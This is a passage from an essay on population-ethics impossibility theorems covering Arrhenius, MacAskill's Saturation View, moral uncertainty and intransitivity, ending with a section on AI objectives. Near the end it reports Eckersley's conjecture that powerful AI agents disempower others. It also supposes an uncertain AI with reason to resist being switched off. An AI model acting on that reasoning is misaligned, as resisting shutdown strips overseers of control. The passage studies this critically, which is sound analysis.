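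Average utilitarianism has the same problem. If 1,000 people exist at level 100, adding ten tormented lives at −100 lowers the average to about 98. Adding 1,000 lives at level 90 lowers it to 95, so the view ranks adding the tormented lives above adding a thousand very good ones. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* considers a broad class of variable-value views and proves that, given a fairly mild assumption about very large populations, those that avoid the Repugnant Conclusion imply the Sadistic Conclusion.

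Weak Non-Sadism can be challenged, though it may look impossible to reject. Some philosophers escape the Mere Addition Paradox by saying that extra barely good lives can make the world worse. They must think that such lives can make it *much* worse. If we start with trillions of excellent lives and add enough barely good ones, the result must rank below a population that contains only barely good lives. Adding a million tormented lives to those trillions instead would perhaps do less harm.

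A later theorem, the Additive Impossibility Result, rules out this way of avoiding the impossibility. It replaces Weak Non-Sadism with the condition that some population of tormented lives, existing alone, is worse than any population consisting only of lives worth living. This condition involves no additions, so doubts about adding good lives don't affect it.

The theorem keeps finite fine-grainedness, General Non-Extreme Priority and a version of Non-Elitism, with "better" in place of "at least as good". Its remaining condition, which is similar to Weak Quality Addition, is that adding some number of excellent lives to any background population is better than adding some fixed number of very bad lives plus any number of barely good ones. The proof runs as follows, using invented numbers.

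1. Start with a billion people at level 1.
2. Let 1,000,002 of them fall to −101, and let the rest rise to level 2. This is better, by the same two-stage trade-off that led to the Very Repugnant Conclusion.
3. Replace two of the people at −101 and everyone at level 2 with ten people at level 100. This is better, by the quality condition. There are now a million people at −101 and ten at 100.
4. Put everyone at −100. The ten lose 200 units each, and each of the million gains one. This is better, by repeated use of Non-Elitism.

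The argument so far implies that 1,000,010 tormented lives are better than a billion lives worth living, which contradicts the new condition if that many tormented lives are enough for it to apply. Average utilitarianism meets the new condition, because a population of tormented lives always has a negative average, but it fails the quality condition when the background population is miserable. Critical-level views fail the new condition outright, because they rank 27 million good lives against a million tormented ones the same way whether or not anyone else exists.

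### Putting suffering first

Knutsson's objection to General Non-Extreme Priority is part of a more radical view. He thinks that there is no positive welfare, that adding people never makes an outcome better in itself, and that the best possible population size is zero. He borrows the philosopher Christoph Fehige's comparison of a person with no frustrated desires to a barrel filled to the rim, which can lose water but can't be made any fuller.

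One can put suffering first without denying that happiness exists. Clark Wolf ranks outcomes first by how much misery they contain and lets other principles decide between outcomes with equal misery. If we measure misery by the sum of all negative welfare and break ties by total welfare, this ranking satisfies the other four conditions. An equal population whose members are all better off has either less misery, or the same misery and more total welfare. Enough gains for worse-off people make up for one person's slight loss. Adding tormented lives is always worse than adding lives worth living, however many barely good lives are added along with the tormented ones. The ranking violates only General Non-Extreme Priority, so it offers a way out of the theorem.

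This option implies that ten billion excellent lives together with a single life at −1 would be worse than an empty world. Knutsson welcomes this result, and says that the dispute comes down to judgements on which he disagrees with most of the field. He is right that the theorem gives him no reason to change his mind. But most people who look for a satisfactory population ethics want it to imply that a wonderful future would be better than none.

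A milder version would give absolute priority only to lives below some welfare threshold, say −50. Then lifting one person from −51 to −50 would matter more than giving any number of people excellent lives instead of barely good ones, but lifting someone from −50 to −49 would not. It is hard to see why one slight step would be so much more important than the next.

### Acting under uncertainty

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill defends longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. He discusses population ethics because it "greatly affects how we should evaluate the end of civilisation" (quoted in Schliesser 2023, *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that*). MacAskill presents an argument close to that of the Second Theorem and leans towards accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, but his case for longtermism doesn't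 depend on being certain of it. He proposes weighing the total view and critical-level views by their plausibility, which in effect gives a low but positive critical level. The end of civilisation would then still be a great loss if future lives would be good enough.

Schliesser objects that people can want civilisation to survive for the sake of peace, leisure or the arts and sciences, without having a theory of the welfare of possible people. That is true, but someone who also cares about welfare still needs to know whether the absence of future lives counts as a loss.

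Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord examined this kind of hedging in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology* (2017). They suppose we multiply the value each theory assigns to an outcome by our confidence in the theory, and add up the results. As the number of lives at stake grows, totalism and critical-level views tend to determine how the outcomes rank, even if we think them unlikely.

For example, suppose that we have 95% confidence in average utilitarianism and 5% in totalism, and that ten billion people live at level 50. To compare the theories, we treat one unit of average welfare as equal to ten billion units of total welfare. If a larger population lived at level 40 instead, the average would fall by ten units, a loss of 95 billion after weighting by our confidence. With 60 billion people, the total would rise by 1,900 billion, a weighted gain of 95 billion, which equals the loss. We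 should prefer any population larger than that at level 40, because the loss in average welfare stays the same while the gain in total welfare grows without limit. The figure of 60 billion depends on the exchange rate between the theories, and there is no agreed way to set one.

Hedging between theories may be a sensible way to act, but it does not avoid the theorem. A weighted sum of theories is itself a ranking of populations, so it must violate one of the conditions or rely on a failure of finite fine-grainedness. If we divide our confidence equally between totalism and a critical level of 5, we get a critical level of 2.5. Adding lives at level 1 then makes the world worse, so the combined view still implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

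### The Saturation View

MacAskill has since proposed a new theory in *The Saturation View* (2026), a Forethought draft that he wrote out of joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. He starts from the claim that, on almost every existing theory, the best use of a given stock of resources would be to make endless copies of whichever life yields the most welfare per unit of resources. Digital minds might one day make this possible. MacAskill thinks that a varied population of excellent lives would be better, even if each were slightly less good than the life we could copy.

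The theory arranges kinds of life or experience on a map, with similar kinds close together. Each life or experience adds its welfare to its own place and a little to the places nearby. The value of a place rises with the welfare there, but at a decreasing rate, and never exceeds a fixed limit. The value of the world is the sum of these values for positive welfare, minus a similar sum for negative welfare.

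MacAskill's toy version has nine kinds of life, eight for high welfare and one for low, and a total welfare of *x* at a place is worth *x*/(*x* + 1). Level 1 counts as high on the toy's scale. If we ignore the effect on nearby places, eight people at level 1 are together worth 8/9 when they all live the same kind of life and 4 when they live eight different kinds, although their welfare is the same in both cases.

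This blocks the Repugnant Conclusion, because barely good lives all belong to the one low-welfare kind. Their total value stays below 1 however many there are, while excellent lives of the eight other kinds can together approach 8. MacAskill acknowledges that barely good lives are confined to one kind partly because this avoids the conclusion. He also leans towards applying the theory to experiences instead of whole lives, which implies a version of the Repugnant Conclusion in which people have great joys that only just outweigh their sufferings. He doesn't find that version repugnant.

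According to MacAskill, the theory can also avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion and its variants about additions, but it violates General Non-Extreme Priority. Suppose that each of the eight high-welfare kinds already has 999 units. Further excellent lives can then add less than 0.008 in total, while raising one person from −1 to −0.9 adds about 0.026 if nobody else suffers in a similar way. No number of excellent lives can therefore outweigh this slight benefit. MacAskill proposes replacing the condition with a restricted principle that applies only where there is still room for more value. He expects it to cover the vast majority of situations, because the ceiling matters only when there are enormous numbers of near-copies.

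If lives are the units, the formula also violates other conditions. Eight people with the same kind of life at level 2 are worth about 0.94, less than the eight people with different kinds of life at level 1. That contradicts Egalitarian Dominance, unless variety counts as one of the "other things" that have to be equal. Non-Elitism fails when the worse-off people lead very common kinds of life, because their gains then count for almost nothing. MacAskill admits that the theory would favour people with unusual lives over worse-off people with ordinary ones, which is a major reason he prefers to apply it to experiences. Weak Non-Sadism still holds, since a life worth living never lowers the sum and a life not worth living never raises it.

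MacAskill regards the problems he raises about very bad worlds as the strongest argument against the theory. If suffering also has a ceiling, a world with 9,999 units of one kind of suffering can get only 0.0001 worse through more of the same kind, even if we add a trillion more victims. Adding one life at level 0.001, of a kind that does not yet exist, makes the world almost 0.001 better. Creating the trillion victims and the one barely good life would therefore be better than doing nothing. MacAskill calls this the problem of "cheap suffering".

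Removing the ceiling on suffering would leave the one on happiness, so enough lives with welfare just below zero could outweigh any amount of bliss, and tiny risks of vast suffering would dominate every decision. MacAskill replies that every theory that limits how bad things can get and ranks risky options by expected value faces some version of the problem that added suffering can count for almost nothing. That is a fair defence against rival theories with such a limit, but totalism has no such limit and never treats a trillion tormented lives as making the world only slightly worse.

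### Agreement on climate policy

Giving up any of the conditions has a serious drawback, but which one we give up may matter less in practice than in theory. Climate change is a good test, because it affects both how many people will live and how well they will live. In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics*, Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears argue that rival axiologies may recommend the same policy.

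Suppose a government is trying to maximise average welfare. The damage that warming does to average welfare already justifies cutting emissions as fast as is politically feasible. If the government switches to totalism, and warming would also reduce the number of future people, it has a further reason to cut emissions but cannot feasibly cut them any faster. Budolfson and Spears cite calculations of the best carbon tax under each view. Both taxes would go further than current policies, and very probably further than is feasible.

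Population policy is unlikely to reopen the disagreement in the next few decades. Budolfson and Spears estimate that even if birth and death rates had moved immediately to replacement levels, there would be about nine billion people in 2050 instead of ten billion, and emissions would be only about 10% lower.

They say that this agreement depends on the facts. If governments could fine-tune their policies, the theories might differ on the exact pace of cuts or on which industries should go first. The argument also works only when the theories favour moving in the same direction, which they don't on human extinction. Under totalism, the loss of a long and happy future is a catastrophe, whereas Knutsson ranks an empty world above every other.

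## Would a looser idea of "better than" help, in ethics or in the goals of an AI?

All the proofs so far use transitivity to link their comparisons. If we dropped it, we could accept every comparison in the circle from P1 to P5 without contradicting ourselves. Alternatively, we could keep transitivity and say that some populations can't be ranked against each other. Philosophers have tried both ideas in the hope of keeping everything else.

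### Giving up transitivity

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels deny that "better than" is transitive. Some of their best-known cases are series of pains in which each pain is slightly milder than the one before but lasts so much longer that it seems worse overall. Such a series might start with a year of torture and end with a mild headache that lasts for millions of years. Yet most people think that the torture is worse than the headache. Temkin's explanation is that different factors can matter in different comparisons, so even if each pain is worse than the one before, the last need not be worse than the first. On this view, the impossibility theorems are further evidence against transitivity.

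John Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better" means, as he thinks it is for every comparative. If Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, it follows from the meaning of "taller" that Ann is taller than Carl. But in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* (2022), Arrhenius points to an older tradition, which includes Franz Brentano and A. C. Ewing, on which "better" means "what we ought to prefer". What we ought to prefer may depend on the available options, and then transitivity can fail. So an appeal to the meaning of "better" doesn't settle whether it is transitive.

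Arrhenius argues that giving up transitivity would not be enough anyway. Take four populations from the proof of the Second Theorem:

- A: ten people at level 100
- B: ten people at level 101 and 1,990 at level 1
- C: 2,000 people at level 2
- D: 2,000 people at level 3

Suppose we judge that B is better than A, C is better than B, and A is better than C. These judgements are consistent if "better than" is not transitive. But if A, B and C are the only options, whichever one we choose, we could have chosen a better one. This violates what Arrhenius calls Maximality, the principle that in any set of populations at least one is not worse than any other.

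It also causes trouble for consequentialists, who think that an act is right exactly when its outcome is at least as good as every alternative. None of the three outcomes passes this test, so every choice is wrong. A consequentialist could accept that this is a moral dilemma and advise us to avoid such situations. They could instead say that when no outcome passes the test, the available acts are neither right nor wrong. Arrhenius replies by adding an outcome in which everyone has a terrible life. Choosing it would obviously be wrong, but the amended theory implies that it would be neither right nor wrong.

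Someone who denies transitivity can accept Maximality and all five conditions of the Sixth Theorem as Arrhenius states them. Only one comparison in the theorem's circle uses "better", and the other four use "at least as good", so P4 is the only population that must be worse than another. To restore the impossibility, we have to replace "at least as good" with "better" and consider a set that also contains all the populations in between, from the long chains of slight steps. This is a small change, because the conditions leave the numbers open. Anyone who thinks that ten excellent lives are at least as good as some slight benefit will probably think that eleven are better.

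### When every act is wrong

Perhaps ethics doesn't need to rank populations. It could just tell us which acts are right in each situation. David Boonin thinks the Mere Addition Paradox has a solution if we state it in terms of what we ought to do, and that the original version then loses its moral significance.

His view has some support, because whether an act is right can depend on the alternatives. Parfit's example is a woman who could have a child with a mild disability. If her only alternative is to have no child, either choice is plausibly permissible. Either choice is also plausibly permissible if her options are to have no child or to have the same child without the disability. But if all three options are open, it seems wrong to have the child with the disability. Permissibility therefore doesn't carry over from pairs of options to larger sets in the way transitivity would require.

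Arrhenius gets around this by stating conditions that are meant to hold whatever other options are available. Under Normative Egalitarian Dominance, it is wrong to choose a population if we could instead choose a perfectly equal one of the same size in which everyone is better off. The other conditions have the form "if it is wrong to choose one population, it is also wrong to choose another". His example of this form is two neighbours, George and Tony, who equally need help with their gardens. If it would be wrong to help Tony, perhaps because you have promised to help your aunt, it would also be wrong to help George.

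Now suppose that we must choose between A, B, C and D.

1. Choosing C is wrong, because everyone would be better off in D.
2. Choosing B is therefore wrong too, since C is perfectly equal and has higher average welfare.
3. Choosing A is therefore wrong, since B makes the original ten better off and adds only lives worth living.
4. Choosing D is therefore wrong, because if it is wrong to choose a population of excellent lives, it is also wrong to choose one of barely good lives.

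Every available act is wrong, which conflicts with Jan Österberg's principle that in any situation an agent can do something that isn't wrong.

Boonin could reject step 3 by saying that we should choose A, and that choosing B is wrong only because A is available. Arrhenius grants that this version of Dominance Addition may not be sensitive enough to context, but he says that a similar proof works with conditions closer to those of the Sixth Theorem. One of them is, roughly, that there is some number of horrible lives that it is wrong to add if we could add lives worth living instead. It is hard to think of a further option that would make adding the horrible lives acceptable. So moving from "better" to "ought" doesn't remove the conflict, unless we accept that some situations leave us with no permissible choice.

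### Leaving some pairs unranked

The Sixth Theorem already allows a ranking to leave some populations unranked against each other, but four of Arrhenius's five conditions require one population to be at least as good as another. A ranking that leaves those two populations unranked fails the condition that compares them.

Incompleteness therefore helps only if we weaken some of the conditions from "at least as good" to "not worse". The weaker relation is not transitive. In an example of Parfit's, being a doctor might not be worse for you than being a writer, and being a slightly less successful writer might not be worse than being a doctor. But being the less successful writer would still be worse than being the more successful one.

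Weakening a single comparison in the circle does not remove the contradiction. If we say only that P1 is not worse than P2, the other four comparisons still lead from P2 through P3, P4 and P5 to P1. By transitivity, P2 is then better than P1, which contradicts the weakened claim. The contradiction disappears if we also leave P4 and P5 unranked. We can then say that P5 is at least as good as P1, that P2 is at least as good as P3, and that P3 is better than P4, without ranking P1 or P5 against P2, P3 or P4.

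We still need a reason to leave those particular pairs unranked. Broome's theory leaves two different comparisons unsettled, the ones based on Weak Non-Sadism and on Weak Quality Addition. It is a critical-level view, but Broome calls the level neutral and thinks its position is vague. Suppose the level could be anywhere from 0 to 4, and one population is definitely better than another only if it is better wherever we put the level. Adding many lives at level 1 is then neither definitely better nor definitely worse than adding a few tormented lives, because it is worse if the neutral level is 4 and better if it is 0.

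Broome himself noticed a serious problem with such views, which he calls greediness. Start with a million lives at level 100 and add 101 million lives at level 2. If the neutral level is 4, each new life makes the world worse by two units, and the value of the whole population falls to −106 million, which is lower than the −104 million for a million lives at −100. If the neutral level is 0, the first population is far better. So if the range of neutral levels includes both 0 and 4, a population in which every life is worth living is not definitely better than one in which every life is torment. Thornley (2023), in *Papers in Population Ethics*, proves that every view with a range of neutral levels has a consequence of this kind or its mirror image.

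### Parfit's appeal to imprecision

Parfit's last attempt to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion also relied on incompleteness. He thought that neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, but that they weren't precisely equal either. If they had been, a slightly better Bach would have been a greater genius than Einstein. Parfit called such things "imprecisely equally good" and thought the imprecision would remain even if we knew all the facts.

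In a 2014 lecture, he suggested that two populations are less precisely comparable if they contain different numbers of people. Broome had already objected that numbers alone could not have this effect. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, explains the objection with Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting in the Second World War and caring for his mother. The student's options are hard to compare because patriotism and love are different values. If one population is just larger than another, it contains more of the same value, so there is no conflict between values to make the comparison imprecise.

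Arrhenius criticised the proposal too, in *Population Ethics and Different-Number-Based Imprecision* (2016). His paper was due to appear in the same journal issue as Parfit's lecture, and Parfit changed his view at the last minute because of it. In the published version, *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), the imprecision comes from a conflict between values, chiefly between the quality of the best things in people's lives and the amount of welfare. The best things include art, science, deep love and moral goodness, and Parfit imagined that lives at level 2 might contain none of them.

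Arrhenius replied after Parfit's death, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, where he considers the routes to the Repugnant Conclusion one at a time. The simplest is the First Theorem's series of steps, in which a larger population makes up for each slight drop in welfare. Parfit answers that at each step the larger population would be at most imprecisely equally good. This relation isn't transitive, so we can take any number of steps and still say that the first population is better than the last. Arrhenius thinks this might work if the best things in life disappear along the way.

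The next route uses Dominance Addition and Inequality Aversion. We start with excellent lives, raise them to level 101, and add people at level 95. Then we move everyone to level 99. Parfit says the equal population is imprecisely equally good rather than better, because the best lives have become slightly worse in quality. He admits this is hard to believe when the loss is so small, but finds the Repugnant Conclusion much harder to believe. Arrhenius replies that there may be no conflict of values here. The people who rise from 95 to 99 may gain more of the best things than the others lose, or everyone may keep the same good things while pain is spread more evenly.

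Pain raises a more general difficulty. Arrhenius imagines a life that is splendid for sixty years and then full of horrible suffering for twenty. It contains the best things in life, yet as a whole it may be barely worth living. Parfit knew of this case, which he called Roller-Coaster Z, and set it aside. But if his appeal to imprecision can't rule out the Repugnant Conclusion for lives like these, it can't rule it out for drab lives either, because Egalitarian Dominance implies that the same number of people with drab but slightly better lives would be a better population still.

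Thornley's work gives Parfit's defenders a possible reply. On his Imprecise Exchange Rates View, there is no single correct rate for weighing happiness against suffering. Suppose the weight on happiness can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on suffering. A roller-coaster life with 9 units of happiness and 6 of suffering then barely counts as good. A drab life with 1 unit of happiness and no suffering is neither better nor worse than the roller-coaster life. To be better at every rate, the drab life would need more than 5 units of happiness, and it might then no longer be drab. So there may be no drab life that is only slightly better than the roller-coaster life.

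But Thornley's view doesn't support Parfit's conclusion, because it counts a life with a little happiness and no suffering as good at every exchange rate. A large enough population of such lives is therefore better than any population of excellent ones. Thornley accepts this and suggests picturing such a life as dreamless sleep with a gumdrop's worth of pleasure, rather than as a bored human being eating potatoes. He says this result then no longer strikes him as so repugnant.

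In his last reply, Arrhenius replaces Inequality Aversion with Non-Elitism, in which only one person loses, and only slightly. Even if one loss and one gain are hard to compare, he says, adding enough gainers should eventually end the difficulty. To block the argument, Parfit must hold that at some step no number of gainers would end it. If something as important as love disappears at that step, it is hard to call the loss slight, and the dispute about finite fine-grainedness returns. If nothing important disappears, it is hard to see which values conflict.

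### Should an AI have a complete ranking of outcomes?

A mathematical objective usually gives an AI system a complete ranking of outcomes, because every outcome gets a score. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have such objectives. His examples include autonomous weapons, tools that assess the risk that criminal defendants pose, and systems that allocate doctors' time. He thinks the theorems apply to any measure such systems might maximise, including the quality-adjusted life years that Britain's National Health Service uses.

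Eckersley argues that a system wouldn't avoid the problem by learning its goals from people, because the theorems describe people's judgements as well as philosophers' principles. In a common method, people say which of two outcomes they prefer, and training produces a function that scores outcomes to match. Suppose that people judge the five pairs in the circle as Arrhenius's conditions require. No set of scores can match all five judgements, because ranking by score is always transitive. Even with more training data, the system must either get one of the judgements wrong or have some way to represent uncertainty. Eckersley also thinks it would be irresponsible for designers to simply choose which condition to violate while people disagree so much.

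He prefers to make the system's objective uncertain, in one of two ways. The first is to use a partial order, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proves that any such order must leave at least two comparisons in a cycle unranked, for the same reason that leaving only P1 and P2 unranked was not enough. He describes this as failing to satisfy two conditions with certainty, but both comparisons could come from the same moral principle, such as Non-Elitism, which the full proof of the Sixth Theorem uses a great many times.

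The second way is to give the system probabilities, such as a 70% chance that one outcome is better than another. Any complete ranking violates at least one of the comparisons in a cycle, so if we divide our confidence among such rankings, the comparisons' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 100%. In a cycle of *n* comparisons, at least one therefore has a probability of violation of 1/*n* or more, which is 20% for the five-step circle. If we are certain of Egalitarian Dominance, at least one of the other four comparisons has a probability of violation of 25% or more.

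These figures depend on how we count the steps. The comparison of P4 with P5 summarises a long chain of slight trade-offs. If we count each as a separate step, *n* is enormous and 1/*n* is close to zero. A system could then be almost certain of every slight trade-off and still be quite unsure about the large one.

Eckersley calls an agent that can't rank its options "torn", and he admits it is hard to say what such an agent should do. It could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the options as equally good, or do research to break the tie. Doing nothing sometimes has the worst consequences of all the options. Treating unranked options as equal can leave you worse off after a series of choices. For example, an adviser who does this might move you from writer to doctor, and later from doctor to slightly less successful writer. Asking a human is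 more sensible, but the human has the same conflicting intuitions. A looser ranking leaves the hard choice to whatever rule or person breaks the tie.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower other agents, and that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless those other agents probably threaten "a wide range of objectives". He gives no proof or experiment for either conjecture, only an analogy with totalitarian politics, which has often rested on moral certainty. The exception in the second conjecture is broad. Suppose an AI is unsure which of ten goals is correct, but being switched off would prevent it from achieving any of them. People who can switch it off then threaten all ten, and its uncertainty gives it no reason to let them switch it off.

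It is also unclear how far the theorems apply to a system that follows instructions within fixed limits, because it need not rank populations at all. If a health ministry tells it to maximise quality-adjusted life years, the ministry has supplied the ranking and is responsible for choosing it. Limits can also stop a system from acting on the worst implications of its ranking. A totalist system banned from creating tormented lives would never bring about the Very Repugnant Conclusion, even though it ranks that outcome as better.

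The ban would force the system to choose P2 over P1, with its one tormented life, however many excellent lives we added to P1. In such cases the system's designers have in effect given up General Non-Extreme Priority. That may not matter much for a system that allocates doctors' time, which will never face this choice, but it would matter more for one that can decide who comes into existence.
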